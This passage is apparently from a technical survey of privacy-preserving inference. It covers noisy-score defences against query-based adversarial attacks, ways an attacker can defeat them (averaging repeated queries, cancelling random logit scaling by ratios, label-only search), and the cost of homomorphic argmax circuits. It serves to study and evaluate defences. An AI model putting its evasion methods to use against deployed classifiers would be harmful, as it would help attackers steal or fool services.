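where Δ₁ and Δ₂ are independent draws from the standard normal distribution. Their difference has variance 2, so the noise in the comparison has standard deviation σ√2. The client gets the direction wrong if this noise has the opposite sign to A and is larger than |A|. The chance of that is

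½ − ½ erf(|A| / 2σ),

where erf is the error function, which rises from 0 to 1 as its argument grows from zero. (The 2022 paper left out the second ½, which gives negative probabilities for large |A|.)

With σ = 0.1, the value in the experiments, and a step that changes the score by 0.05, |A|/2σ is 0.25 and erf(0.25) is 0.276, so the client misjudges the step with probability 0.36. If |A| is replaced by the margin between two classes, the same formula gives the chance that noise swaps them in a single answer. For a margin of 0.5, that chance is only 0.0002, and Xue and colleagues report that most CIFAR-10 images have a larger margin. The defence can therefore disturb an attacker's small steps without changing most honest clients' labels.

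In the CIFAR-10 tests, the accuracy on ordinary images and the share of attacks that failed were as follows:

| Defence | Accuracy | Failed, any wrong class | Failed, chosen class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise on the input | 72.86% | 2.03% | 39.22% |
| Noise on the input and in training | 73.71% | 10.39% | 56.33% |
| Training on adversarial images | 67.88% | 49.08% | 86.20% |
| RobPI | 74.10% | 56.17% | 88.04% |
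| RobPI with noise in training | 74.55% | 63.36% | 91.88% |

The first defence, from *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2021), adds noise to every incoming query. Xue and colleagues attribute its poor result to the squaring layers, which they say shrink small disturbances before they reach the scores. RobPI does better against both kinds of attack without sacrificing accuracy. Training the network with noise of varying strength improves it further. On the retinal images, this version stopped 88.67% of attacks aimed at a chosen class and 66.41% of the others, with an accuracy of 68.09%.

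More than a third of untargeted attacks on CIFAR-10 still succeeded, within about 200 queries. According to the abstract, RobPI also increases the number of queries an attacker needs by more than ten times. This can't be confirmed from the table, because the attackers used about 200 or 300 queries under every defence.

### Averaging the noise away

A client can reduce the noise by sending the same image several times and averaging the answers. With n repeats, the standard deviation of the noise falls by a factor of √n. In the example above, four repeats reduce σ from 0.1 to 0.05, and the chance of misjudging the step falls from 0.36 to 0.24. Reducing that chance to 5% takes 22 repeats of each image. Doubling the step size cuts the number of repeats to about a quarter, because the number is proportional to the square of σ/|A|.

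Xue and colleagues tested the version of RobPI with noise in training against attacks that sent each query two to five times. On CIFAR-10, the share of targeted attacks that failed dropped from 91.88% to 83.52% with three repeats, but was back at 91.98% with five. For untargeted attacks, the failure rate fell from 63.36% to 54.76% with four repeats. On the retinal images, two repeats lowered the failure rate for targeted attacks from 88.67% to 71.85%. The total number of queries was fixed, so a client with 300 queries could try only 60 changes if it sent each one five times. The recovery at five repeats reflects this limit, and a client with a larger query allowance could use both more repeats and more changes.

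Averaging isn't necessarily the best use of extra queries. Suppose the client always moves in whichever direction looks better. If it is right 64% of the time and wrong 36%, it makes 28% of the progress it would make without noise, so it needs about 3.6 times as many comparisons. Repeating each comparison four times raises that progress to 52%, but each comparison then takes four times as many queries. By this estimate, the client would do better to accept the errors than to average them out.

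In Dashtbani and colleagues' tests, however, averaging worked slightly better than using the same query limit for more steps. They added noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the raw scores of a ResNet-18 and limited Square Attack to 1,000 steps. The attack succeeded on 56.51% of images without averaging and on 69.91% with ten repeats per step, which allowed it up to 10,000 queries. In another of their tests, Square Attack was allowed 10,000 queries without averaging and succeeded on 66.19%.

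PI-Attack is more sensitive to noise than it needs to be. In the published procedure, the client compares each new score with the last one it accepted. If that score was low by chance, the client keeps comparing against it and rejects real improvements. A client who expected noise could query the current image again before each comparison. Xue and colleagues' defence rates may therefore be too high for an attacker who does this.

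Earlier studies disagree about whether an attacker can defeat output noise by averaging repeated queries. *Mitigating Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Output Noise Perturbation* (2021) found that its defence withstood repeated queries, with noise as small as 0.0001. *Output Randomization* (2021) found that averaging a modest number of samples defeated the noise, but its attacker had full access to the model. The formula suggests that very weak noise can work because an attack that estimates gradients from tiny changes to the input produces tiny changes in the scores, which even slight noise can hide. An attacker would naturally respond by making larger changes to the input.

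### Does a non-zero mean help?

Xue and colleagues propose two remedies for averaging. The first is to draw the noise from a distribution with a mean of 3 instead of 0, on the grounds that repeated queries would then no longer average to the true score. That is correct, but the client doesn't need the true score. It needs the difference between two scores, and there the mean cancels:

(M₂ + 3 + σΔ₂) − (M₁ + 3 + σΔ₁) = (M₂ − M₁) + σ(Δ₂ − Δ₁).

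Here M₁ and M₂ are the true scores. The right-hand side is the same as with zero-mean noise, and so is the chance of misjudging a step, with or without averaging. A mean that is the same for every class also cancels when the client compares classes within one answer.

With a mean of 3, the share of targeted CIFAR-10 attacks that failed under averaging nevertheless rose from 83.52% to 90.74%, and the untargeted share rose from 54.76% to 64.19%. Accuracy hardly changed, at 74.53%. Xue and colleagues' formula can't account for the gain if the mean is constant, because a constant cancels when the client subtracts one answer from another. A mean that changed at random would only add noise, which the client could also average away. The table has no error bars, so chance may have contributed to the gain, and some detail of how the attack handled the shifted scores may have too.

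The second remedy, adding the noise one layer earlier, raised the targeted figure only to 85.77% and lowered accuracy to 70.83%. If only a linear layer follows, zero-mean noise still has mean zero when it reaches the scores, so averaging removes it as before.

### Other ways to disguise scores

Random Logit Scaling, Dashtbani and colleagues' own defence, multiplies the raw scores by a new random positive factor for each query. This never changes the label, and a CKKS server could do it with a single multiplication. With factors between 0.5 and 1,000, Square Attack succeeded on 43.05% of CIFAR-10 images, compared with 66.19% under added noise.

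A client can also cancel the random factor, which the averaging attack doesn't do. With three or more classes, the client can divide the difference between two scores by the difference between another pair. The result is an exact number that changes smoothly with the image. This also works if the service returns softmax probabilities, since their log-ratios are differences between the scaled scores.

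Javeri and colleagues use a defence without randomness. For each query, their server computes how the scores depend on the input, then returns slightly false probabilities chosen to point the attacker in the wrong direction. With 1,000 queries and a limit on the largest change to any pixel value, this reduced Square Attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 from 99.38% to 30.71%, while added noise reduced it to 64.09%. But the server has to calculate derivatives and solve an optimisation problem for every answer, which on encrypted data would probably take far more computation than an argmax.

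### The comparison that is missing

Xue and colleagues show that noise hinders a few score-based attacks within a few hundred queries. Their experiments don't show whether noise protects a service as well as hiding the scores would, because they don't include encrypted argmax or an attacker who works from labels alone.

Noisy scores also give the client a label, so any attack that works with noisy labels also works against RobPI. At σ = 0.1, the noise makes labels unreliable only where the margin is small. With a margin of 0.05, the two leading classes swap places in 36% of answers, so the client has to repeat the query and take a majority vote. Farther from the boundary, the noise barely affects a label-only search. Dashtbani and colleagues acknowledge that their defence, which leaves every label unchanged, has limited effect on label-only attacks.

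A server could also combine the two defences by adding noise to the encrypted scores and then taking the argmax. The client would learn only which noisy score was largest, which is less than it learns under RobPI. The server would still have the overhead of the argmax, but the noise would add almost nothing to it.

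## Phoenix and its successor: how a server finds the largest score without decrypting

Replacing encrypted scores with a label takes far more computation than adding noise to them, and researchers came to it in two steps. The first encrypted classifiers returned raw scores and left the client to find the largest. According to *An Efficient Homomorphic Argmax Approximation for Privacy-Preserving Neural Networks* (Zhang, Duan and Lu, 2024), Lee and colleagues then proposed computing softmax on the server so that the client would see only probabilities. Truong and colleagues, among others, argued that probabilities still reveal too much and that the server should return the argmax. The log-ratio attack on softmax shows that they are right when the last layer is linear.

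The first efficient argmax for CKKS came with Phoenix, a system that Jovanović, Fischer and colleagues (2022) presented in *Private and Reliable Neural Network Inference*. Its main purpose is to guarantee that a small change to the input would not have changed the label. For a handwritten digit, the server makes 128 copies of the encrypted image, adds different noise to each, classifies them all and counts the votes for each digit. Each vote is a label, so the server has to take the argmax of every copy's scores before it can count the votes. Jovanović and colleagues state that keeping the model private is not one of their security goals, though they mention the lower risk of model stealing as an additional benefit.

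### Comparing two encrypted numbers

To compare a with b, the server needs the sign of a − b, which is +1 if a is larger and −1 if b is larger. CKKS offers only additions, multiplications and rotations, so the server has to approximate the sign with a polynomial. The sign function jumps at zero and polynomials are continuous, so no polynomial can match it close to zero. *Conditionals in Homomorphic Encryption and Machine Learning Applications* (2018) notes that the theorem guaranteeing good polynomial approximations does not cover functions with jumps, and that approximating them anyway takes a very high degree and still gives poor results.

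By a classical inequality, a polynomial of degree n that stays between −1 and 1 on that interval has a slope of at most n at zero, so a steeper slope there requires a higher degree. Phoenix is designed to separate differences of +0.00004 from −0.00004, which would take a single polynomial of degree about 25,000 or more.

The usual way to reach such degrees cheaply, which Cheon and colleagues published in 2020, is to feed the output of one low-degree polynomial into another. Mazzone, Micali and Pronesti (2026), in *Secure Change-Point Detection for Time Series under Homomorphic Encryption*, use these two:

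g(x) = (4589x − 16577x³ + 25614x⁵ − 12860x⁷) / 1024

f(x) = (35x − 35x³ + 21x⁵ − 5x⁷) / 16

The first, g, multiplies small numbers by about 4.5, which moves them away from zero. The second, f, moves numbers that are already near 1 or −1 even closer. Mazzone and colleagues apply g four times and then f twice. Under g, a difference of 0.01 becomes successively 0.045, 0.199, 0.773 and 0.819. The first application of f then brings it to 0.996, and the second to within a billionth of 1. Both polynomials contain only odd powers, so −0.01 goes to −1 in the same way. The whole comparison takes about 25 multiplications and 25 levels.

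A smaller difference needs more steps. The same six polynomials turn a difference of 0.001 into 0.985, which is still a clear answer, but they turn 0.0001 into 0.19, which is too small to be one. Each tenfold reduction in the difference requires about one and a half more applications of g, so the depth grows with the logarithm of 1 divided by the smallest difference the server must resolve.

Once a number is close to 1, making it more precise takes few levels. If it is off by a small δ, one application of f reduces the error to about 4.4δ⁴, which roughly quadruples the number of correct digits. *Encrypted Fixed-Point Multiplication in Quasilinear Complexity* (2026) gives a general form of this result, in which inputs at least ½ away from zero reach an error of 2^−q at a depth proportional to log q.

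Better polynomials save some depth. *Precise Approximation of Convolutional Neural Networks for Homomorphically Encrypted Data* (2021) uses a chain in which each polynomial is the best of its degree for the range of values that the previous one produces. Its definition still excludes an interval around zero. The simpler f and g remain in use because they are easy to implement, which is why *Privacy-Preserving High-Resolution Image Gradient Computation Based on Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (2026) chooses them.

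### Scaling the scores and the smallest margin

These polynomials work only on differences between −1 and 1. Outside that range they grow out of control. At x = 2, for example, g gives −928, which has the wrong sign, and a second application gives about 7 × 10²¹. A network's raw scores can easily differ by 50 or more, so the server first scales them to lie between 0 and 1:

scaled score = (score − Z_min) / (Z_max − Z_min).

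The server can build this step into the weights of the last layer, so it uses no levels. Choosing Z_min and Z_max is difficult because the server never sees the scores. Jovanović and colleagues took the 200 training examples with the most extreme scores, altered them to push the scores further out, and added a safety margin. Their ranges were −80 to 60 for the digit classifier and −10 to 45 for a CIFAR-10 classifier.

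A wide range protects against overflow but shrinks the differences between scaled scores. Phoenix guarantees a correct comparison when two scaled scores differ by at least 0.00004, which is a raw difference of 0.0056 with a range of 140 and 0.0022 with a range of 55. If the two leading classes are closer than that, the answer may be wrong or fall between 0 and 1. Jovanović and colleagues' parameters imply that each additional polynomial makes the comparison about 5.7 times finer and uses four levels, so making it ten times finer takes about five more levels on average.

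Ordinary inputs rarely reach this limit. On 92% of the test digits, at least one noisy copy had two scores too close to compare reliably, but most of these pairs were far down the ranking, where a mistake doesn't affect the winner. The top two scores were too close in at least one copy on only 5% of the digits, even with 128 copies per digit. On CIFAR-10 this happened on 12% of the images, with 64 copies per image.

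Jovanović and colleagues also tried fewer polynomials than their guarantee requires. Using two fewer in the first comparison saves eight levels, and the vote counts were still exactly right on 99.2% of the digits. With four fewer, the counts were right on 61%, although the final answer was right on 97%.

A client searching for the boundary between two classes deliberately seeks inputs whose scores are nearly tied, so it runs into this limit. If the scaled difference changes by 1 along the segment it searches, about 15 halvings bring the difference down to 0.00004, and later labels are unreliable. This doesn't affect the hospital that copies a risk model with ten labels per boundary point, but it hinders a client who wants a near-exact copy. Using fewer levels gives the server this protection but also gives honest clients more wrong labels near a boundary.

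### Phoenix on four scores

Phoenix compares every score with every other and counts how many others each one exceeds. Suppose the four scaled scores are 0.3, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.6. The server places a second copy of them in the next four slots, so that a rotation puts the first score after the last. It then rotates the scores by one place, subtracts the result from the original and applies the sign polynomials to all slots at once. It does the same for rotations of two and three places and adds up the signs.

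| Step | Slot 1 | Slot 2 | Slot 3 | Slot 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Minus the scores rotated by 1 | −0.6 | 0.7 | −0.4 | 0.3 |
| Signs | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Minus the scores rotated by 2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | −0.1 | −0.3 |
| Signs | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Minus the scores rotated by 3 | −0.3 | 0.6 | −0.7 | 0.4 |
| Signs | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Sum of the signs | −1 | 3 | −3 | 1 |
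| Sum, rescaled | −0.50 | 0.17 | −0.83 | −0.17 |
| Final sign | −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Halved, plus ½ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The largest of the C scores wins all its comparisons, so its sum is C − 1, while the runner-up's is C − 3. The server divides each sum by 2C − 2 and subtracts (C − 2)/(2C − 2), so only the winner's value is positive. A final sign evaluation and simple arithmetic turn these values into a one-hot vector, which has a 1 in the winner's slot and 0 in the others. The client decrypts the vector and reads the label from the position of the 1.

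With C classes, the winner's value after rescaling is only 1/(2C − 2) above zero, so more classes make the final sign harder to compute. The published settings guarantee a correct final sign for about ten classes. They use seven polynomials for the first sign and four for the last, and each polynomial takes four levels. One more multiplication clears the unused slots, so the argmax takes 45 levels, compared with five for the digit network, which has a single hidden layer.

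Each of the C − 1 rotated comparisons uses only the original scores, so the server can run them on separate processor cores. Together they use no more levels than one comparison. The other slots of the ciphertext can hold the scores of other noisy copies, so the same operations find the winners for many copies at once.

### A tournament on the same scores

Phoenix ranks all the scores, although the client needs only the largest. Zhang, Duan and Lu replaced the full set of comparisons with a tournament. The server first compares slot 1 with slot 2 and slot 3 with slot 4, then compares the winners in the next round. Each round needs only one sign evaluation because CKKS processes all the pairs together. Multiplying by a vector of ones and zeros sets the slots that contain nothing useful to zero.

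| Step | Slot 1 | Slot 2 | Slot 3 | Slot 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Round 1: difference within each pair | −0.6 | 0 | −0.4 | 0 |
| Sign | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Copied across the pair with opposite signs, plus 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Scores multiplied by this | 0 | 1.8 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Round 2: difference between the winners | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sign | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
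| Copied across both pairs with opposite signs, plus 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum of the marks from both rounds | 2 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Minus 3 | −1 | 1 | −3 | −1 |
| Final sign, halved, plus ½ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The losing scores in round one become zero, so for round two the server can add the two slots of each pair to get the winner's score without knowing which slot it was in. The overall winner gets a mark of 2 in each of the k rounds, for a total of 2k, and every other class totals 2k − 2 or less. The server then subtracts 2k − 1 from each total, which leaves only the winner's total positive.

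The published procedure can give the sign polynomials inputs outside the range where they work. The mark of 2 doubles each surviving score, so the difference between 0.9 and 0.6 in the example is 0.6 in round two instead of 0.3. If the survivors had been 0.9 and 0.1, the difference would have been 1.6, which is outside that range. With 16 classes, the scores reaching the last round are eight times too large. The values entering the final sign can also be as low as −(2k − 1), or −3 in the example. The server can fix both problems by including the necessary divisions in multiplications it already performs. The implementation presumably does something similar, because the results would otherwise be useless.

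### Counting the operations

For C = 2^k classes, Phoenix evaluates the sign polynomials 2^k times, including the final evaluation, and the tournament evaluates them k + 1 times. Both counts match the published procedures.

Phoenix uses 2^k rotations, one to duplicate the scores and 2^k − 1 for the comparisons. Zhang, Duan and Lu give k(k + 1) for the tournament, but their listing uses 2^k − 1 + k(k + 1)/2 because the server adds up the slots of each group one rotation at a time. To get k(k + 1), it would have to add them by doubling, rotating by one place, then two, then four. The tournament would then use fewer rotations than Phoenix from 32 classes upwards, but as printed it always uses more.

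The last two columns of the table give the number of levels that the sign polynomials take at the settings used in both papers.

| Classes | Signs, Phoenix | Signs, tournament | Rotations, Phoenix | Rotations, tournament (stated) | Rotations, tournament (as printed) | Levels, Phoenix | Levels, tournament |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 44 | 72 |
| 8 | 8 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 13 | 44 | 100 |
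| 16 | 16 | 5 | 16 | 20 | 25 | 44 | 128 |
| 32 | 32 | 6 | 32 | 30 | 46 | 44 | 156 |

Above ten classes, Phoenix would need a few more levels than this for its final sign, but its depth would still grow far more slowly than the tournament's. Each tournament round adds another 28 levels because it can't start until the previous one has finished. The tournament saves work but uses up depth, which is usually scarcer in CKKS.

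At the ring size and 50-bit scale that both teams used, 128-bit security allows roughly 70 levels. Phoenix's whole digit service uses 53, but a 16-class tournament needs more than the limit. Zhang, Duan and Lu tested with Microsoft's SEAL library, which has no bootstrapping for CKKS, and they don't explain where the additional levels came from. Their running times are therefore better evidence of how much computation their method requires than of how fast a service with 128-bit security could run.

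### What the 58% refers to

The 2024 paper's abstract credits the tournament with cutting a network's inference latency by 58%. That figure comes from a test of the argmax alone, on 16 random numbers between −1 and 1. The time fell from 285.2 seconds with Phoenix's method to 119.6 with the tournament. For complete networks, the paper reports these results on MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, and on CIFAR-10:

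| Method | MNIST time | MNIST accuracy | CIFAR-10 time | CIFAR-10 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decrypt the scores, then exact argmax | 248.6 s | 95.31% | 2,315.0 s | 45.38% |
| Phoenix's argmax | 427.6 s | 93.93% | 2,493.7 s | 44.46% |
| Tournament | 358.7 s | 94.12% | 2,425.0 s | 44.67% |

The tournament made the whole service 16% faster on MNIST and 3% faster on CIFAR-10. Subtracting the first row from the others shows that, on both datasets, Phoenix's argmax added 179 seconds and the tournament added 110, which is 38% less. With ten classes, Phoenix needs ten sign evaluations and the tournament needs five. Each evaluation therefore took about 18 seconds in Phoenix, the same as in the test on random numbers, and about 22 in the tournament.

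The improvement in accuracy is too small to be meaningful. Each figure comes from 640 images, so the two encrypted methods differ by about one image. On MNIST, Phoenix's argmax misclassifies about nine more images than the exact argmax, and the tournament misclassifies about eight more. Near-ties may explain some of these extra errors, but if the three runs used different images, chance could explain all of them.

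These times probably understate how much returning labels slows a service down. Operations on a CKKS ciphertext are slower the more levels it has left. The network runs first, while the ciphertext still has all the levels reserved for the argmax, so reserving them slows the network down. In Phoenix, the network took 662 of 856 seconds and the argmax 157, a ratio of about four. When Jovanović and colleagues recalculated the figures for equal depth, the ratio was only about two. A service that returned scores could use a much smaller ciphertext from the start. The 248.6 seconds in the first row seem to include this slowdown, since Zhang, Duan and Lu report a single ring size for all their tests. FHEON takes only 13 seconds to classify a digit without an argmax, though with a different network and processor.

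The argmax takes about the same time whatever network comes before it. Adding a layer to Phoenix's digit classifier raised the network's time from 662 to 1,734 seconds, but the argmax still took 158 seconds.

### Argmax under TFHE

Under TFHE, the server can compare encrypted numbers with the same refresh that renews a ciphertext. The refresh outputs an encrypted 1 if the number is above a threshold and an encrypted 0 if it is below. Refreshing a − b with a threshold of zero therefore gives an encrypted 1 if a is larger and an encrypted 0 if b is larger.

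In *SPEED* (Grivet Sébert, Pinot and colleagues, 2020), 250 models trained by different data owners each vote on the label of an image. A server adds up the encrypted votes, uses encrypted argmax to find the winner, and returns it. Returning all the vote totals would have required only additions, but Grivet Sébert and colleagues rejected that option because the totals reveal much more about the owners' data.

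Their server compares every pair of classes and adds up each class's wins. With the four scores above, the classes have 1, 3, 0 and 2 wins. A second refresh, with a threshold of C − 3/2 (2.5 here), returns 1 for the class with three wins and 0 for the rest. This is essentially Phoenix's method, with a refresh replacing each chain of polynomials.

For ten classes, this took just under four seconds on one core of a laptop processor. Phoenix's argmax took 157 seconds on a server with 64 cores, although it handled a whole batch of noisy copies. TFHE looks much faster for a single small argmax, but this comparison leaves out the network. In SPEED, the votes reach the server as new ciphertexts, whereas a classification service would have to run its whole network under TFHE or convert the scores from CKKS before the argmax.

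Because TFHE lacks slots, every comparison is a separate operation and the time grows with the square of the number of classes. At the same speed, 100 classes would take about seven minutes. *AgentCrypt* (2025) found that a related task, sorting 64 encrypted numbers, took about ten times as long under TFHE as under CKKS.

TFHE has a resolution limit too, because noise in a ciphertext can change the result of a close comparison. The encrypted argmax in SPEED agreed with the exact one on 99.4% of MNIST queries. When Grivet Sébert and colleagues had the models vote at random, which makes near-ties common, agreement fell to 90%. They note that other parameters would raise this figure but slow the computation.

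### Newer circuits

*SecPE* (2025), a system that combines a language model's answers to several prompts, describes Phoenix's loop as the state of the art for non-interactive argmax before proposing its own method. Other recent designs reduce the number of sign evaluations, the depth, or both. Kanpak and colleagues' fine-tuning system, for instance, uses a tournament to shorten the sequence of comparisons.

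Mazzone and colleagues compare all pairs with a single sign evaluation. They arrange C scores in a square of C × C slots, once with the scores repeated in every row and once in every column, and subtract one square from the other. Each slot then holds the difference between one pair. This arrangement needs C² slots, so a ciphertext with 65,536 slots has room for 256 scores. *Privacy-Preserving Vertical K-Means Clustering* (2025) uses the same arrangement to find the smallest of several distances.

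The 2026 version also avoids the final sign. After the comparison, the winner's column contains only ones, except in the slot where the winner is compared with itself, which the server corrects to one. Every other column contains at least one zero. Multiplying the entries of each column therefore gives 1 for the winner and 0 for the rest, and the server can do this in log₂ C steps. In the four-score example, the column for 0.6 contains a zero from its comparison with 0.9, so its product is zero.

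With 256 values, this takes 33 multiplications and 33 levels, down from 76 and 51 for the earlier method of ranking the values and picking out the top rank. Phoenix needs more levels, 45 for ten classes, partly because its comparison is finer. Mazzone and colleagues use the circuit to find where a series of measurements changes. Exact ties are rare in that task, and they don't treat ties specially, so two classes tied for first place would each get ½.

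*Efficient Decoding Methods for Language Models on Encrypted Data* (Avitan, Baruch and colleagues, 2025) presents CutMax, an argmax algorithm that uses no comparisons. It subtracts the mean from every score, divides by c times the standard deviation, adds 1 and raises the result to an odd power p. Scores above the mean end up above 1 and grow, while those below it shrink. After a few rounds, the server divides each value by the sum of all the values. The step that takes the most computation is the inverse square root for the standard deviation, which is 1.5 to 2.1 times faster to compute than a sign function of the same accuracy.

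With c = 5 and p = 11, one round turns the scores 0.3, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.6 into shares of 0.9%, 87.4%, 0.3% and 11.3%. A second round raises the largest share to 97%, and with only four classes and these settings, further rounds can't raise it much more. The largest of many values can be much further above the mean, so CutMax suits a language model's vocabulary better than a small classifier. On 151,936 values, it took 4.6 seconds on one H100 graphics processor and always picked the largest, giving it an average share of 98.9%. The remaining 1.1% is spread over the other values, so a client who decrypts the result receives more than a label unless the server removes that remainder first.

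## HE-OFT: the same service measured with scores and with labels

Kanpak and colleagues measured, on the same classifier in their HE-OFT system, how much time it takes to return labels instead of scores and how much harder the classifier becomes to copy. The earlier argmax timings come from circuits tested alone or behind very different networks, so they don't allow this comparison. In HE-OFT, a four-class query takes 2.6 seconds on one processor core if the client receives scores and 443.1 seconds if it receives only the label. An attacker can recover the classifier from 769 answers that contain scores, but needs between 12,000 and 200,000 labels, depending on the number of classes, to build a copy that agrees with the original on 90% of inputs.

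### From features to label

HE-OFT is for organisations that hold similar confidential data and want a joint classifier that none of them can take a copy of. They start from the same public pretrained network, the backbone. For text this is RoBERTa-base, a language model that turns a passage into 768 numbers, called features. Each organisation trains two small additions on its own data: an adapter, which adjusts the backbone, and a head, the final linear layer that turns features into one score per class. It keeps the adapter, encrypts the change in its head, and uploads that change once. The server merges these uploads into a shared head without decrypting them, so no party sees the shared head.

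The organisations are also the clients. A multiparty version of CKKS splits the secret key among the N clients so that any t of them, called a quorum, can decrypt together, but fewer than t cannot. All measurements use t = N, usually with ten clients.

A query goes through five steps:

1. The client runs its text through the backbone and its own adapter without encryption, encrypts the resulting features and sends them to the server.
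2. The server multiplies the encrypted features by the encrypted head to get one encrypted score per class.
3. The server runs a tournament on the scores and carries each class's number along, so that the winner's number comes out at the end.
4. The server sets every slot except the one with the label to zero.
5. Each client in the quorum contributes a share that helps re-encrypt the label under the querying client's own key. Only that client can read the label.

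To return scores, the server would skip the tournament and the mask. The remaining computation is linear in features the client chooses, so the hospital's attack on the laboratory applies directly. Kanpak and colleagues confirmed this by recovering the head from 769 answers, one more than the number of features.

HE-OFT sent 32 real queries through the encrypted service, and every label matched the unencrypted computation, including one where the top two scores differed by only 0.037. A sample of 32 can't rule out occasional errors, but the numerical error in the argmax was about a hundred times smaller than that gap after scaling.

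### Where the 443 seconds go

A tournament needs more multiplications than the ciphertext has levels, so the server has to bootstrap repeatedly. After each bootstrap, a ciphertext has only eight levels. Phoenix avoided bootstrapping by starting with enough levels for the whole computation, which requires larger ciphertexts.

One bootstrap takes about 23 seconds on one core and accounts for nearly all of the waiting time. This is not unusually long, since *PP-STAT* (2025) reports 43.5 seconds with the same software library, Lattigo, at the same ring size, and *FIDESlib* (2025) reports 28.6 seconds for another library, OpenFHE, on a single thread.

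The table divides the measured times into bootstraps and everything else. The last column is a projection, explained below.

| Classes | Tournament rounds | Bootstraps | Everything else | Total, measured on one core | Total, projected with a GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 19 | 12.8 s | 443.1 s | 56.1 s |
| 14 | 4 | 39 | 29.1 s | 919.3 s | 118.0 s |
| 100 | 7 | 69 | 97.8 s | 1,713.1 s | 255.1 s |

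Each of the three bootstrap counts is ten times the number of rounds, minus one. Doubling the number of classes adds one round, and therefore about ten bootstraps, which take nearly four minutes. Classifying into 77 classes takes as long as classifying into 100 because both need the same number of rounds. The number of features hardly affects the time, because the argmax receives only the scores. When Kanpak and colleagues raised the number of features from 768 to 4,096, the time per query changed by at most 4.3%.

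Without the tournament, the server would compare the classes one after another. At about 16 seconds each, the 99 comparisons for a hundred classes would take 26 minutes. The tournament takes seven rounds and 113 seconds, which is fourteen times faster. With four classes, it replaces three comparisons with two rounds, so the gain is much smaller. These timings assume a faster way of restoring levels, in which the clients take part.

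The tournament produces the largest score, but the service needs the number of the class that has it. Carrying the class numbers through the rounds adds 4.4% to the time with four classes and 9.4% with a hundred. The increase is small because the comparisons, which make up most of the computation, are the same with or without them.

Extra processor cores can speed up only the arithmetic inside each operation, because the tournament's rounds run in sequence. In *FIDESlib*'s measurements, 24 threads and an optimised arithmetic library reduced OpenFHE's bootstrap from 28.6 to 12.2 seconds. With the same speedup, a four-class label would still take about three minutes.

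### What a GPU might change

Kanpak and colleagues didn't run the complete service on a graphics processor. They timed one bootstrap on an Nvidia H100, at 2.28 seconds, and substituted that figure for the processor time, leaving the other arithmetic on one core. For four classes this gives

19 × 2.28 + 12.8 = 56.1 seconds.

The same calculation gives 118.0 seconds for 14 classes and 255.1 for a hundred. By the paper's own figures, the bootstraps still take 157 seconds at a hundred classes and the rest takes 98, which contradicts HE-OFT's claim that the other arithmetic becomes the larger part of a query above four classes. HE-OFT projects 0.7 seconds for a service that returns scores, so a label would take 80 times as long as scores, compared with 170 times on one core.

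The projection is probably pessimistic, because 2.28 seconds is slow for a bootstrap on a GPU. Kanpak and colleagues used the Phantom library, which according to *FIDESlib* has no bootstrapping of its own. *FIDESlib*'s software bootstraps a full ciphertext in 0.146 seconds on an RTX 4090, a consumer card, and leaves nine levels, one more than HE-OFT has. At that speed, a four-class label would take about 16 seconds and a hundred-class label about 108.

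Newer bootstrapping results are faster still. *High Throughput Meets Low Latency* (Agulló-Domingo, Pascoe and colleagues, 2026) cites 14.5 milliseconds per bootstrap for a system called Cerium on a single Nvidia B200, at HE-OFT's bootstrapping ring size and with 18 levels left. Nineteen such bootstraps would take 0.28 seconds, so the 12.8 seconds of other arithmetic would take up most of the time. If a GPU also made that arithmetic a hundred times faster, the label would arrive in about 0.4 seconds. *FIDESlib* measured larger speed-ups for single multiplications and rotations.

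Fast bootstrapping may not require a GPU when there are few scores. *TUTTI* (Köstler and Guimarães, 2026) refreshes 256 values in 15 to 34 milliseconds on 32 CPU threads, which is enough values to hold the scores for any task that Kanpak and colleagues tested. But TUTTI relies on secret keys with a special sparse form, which a key made by adding ten clients' shares would not normally have.

These faster figures are all for a single key and different precision and depth settings. Kanpak and colleagues found no GPU library that bootstraps under jointly generated keys. The configuration they measured also adds less masking noise than their security proof assumes, and adding enough would require larger parameters and more time.

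### Traffic in exchange for speed

Clients who share a key can together restore a ciphertext's levels without bootstrapping. Each client contributes a masked share, and the server combines the shares into a fresh ciphertext of the same value. This collective refresh takes much less computation than a bootstrap, but every client has to be online and send data each time.

Kanpak and colleagues timed the argmax alone with both methods:

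| Classes | Clients help restore levels | Server bootstraps alone |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 31.2 s | 400.8 s |
| 14 | 63.7 s | 832.4 s |
| 100 | 113.0 s | 1,468.3 s |

The collective refresh is about thirteen times faster, and at four classes it even beats the GPU projection. But for a hundred-class label, the clients and server must exchange roughly 1.6 GiB, compared with 13.5 MiB when the server bootstraps alone, so HE-OFT uses server bootstrapping. The clients first have to generate 8.7 GiB of bootstrapping keys, which takes 46 seconds, but the traffic saved exceeds the size of the keys by about the sixth query. With fewer classes, this takes more queries because each one needs fewer refreshes.

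Kanpak and colleagues ran these tests on a single processor node, so their times for the collective refresh presumably exclude most of the network delay. Sending 1.6 GiB over a shared 100-megabit-per-second connection would add a little over two minutes. A hundred-class label would then take about four minutes instead of more than 24. The collective refresh might well be the better choice for a few organisations with reliable connections.

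### Which costs come from sharing the key

Most of the 443 seconds does not depend on the number of parties, because once the clients have generated their joint key, the server computes with it as it would with an ordinary one. A single company running the same argmax with the same parameters would wait about as long. *Investigating Privacy Attacks in the Gray-Box Setting to Enhance Collaborative Learning Schemes* (2024) lists the operations that change when CKKS has a shared key: generating the public key and the evaluation keys, decryption, and bootstrapping. HE-OFT avoids the change to bootstrapping by having the clients generate bootstrapping keys in advance.

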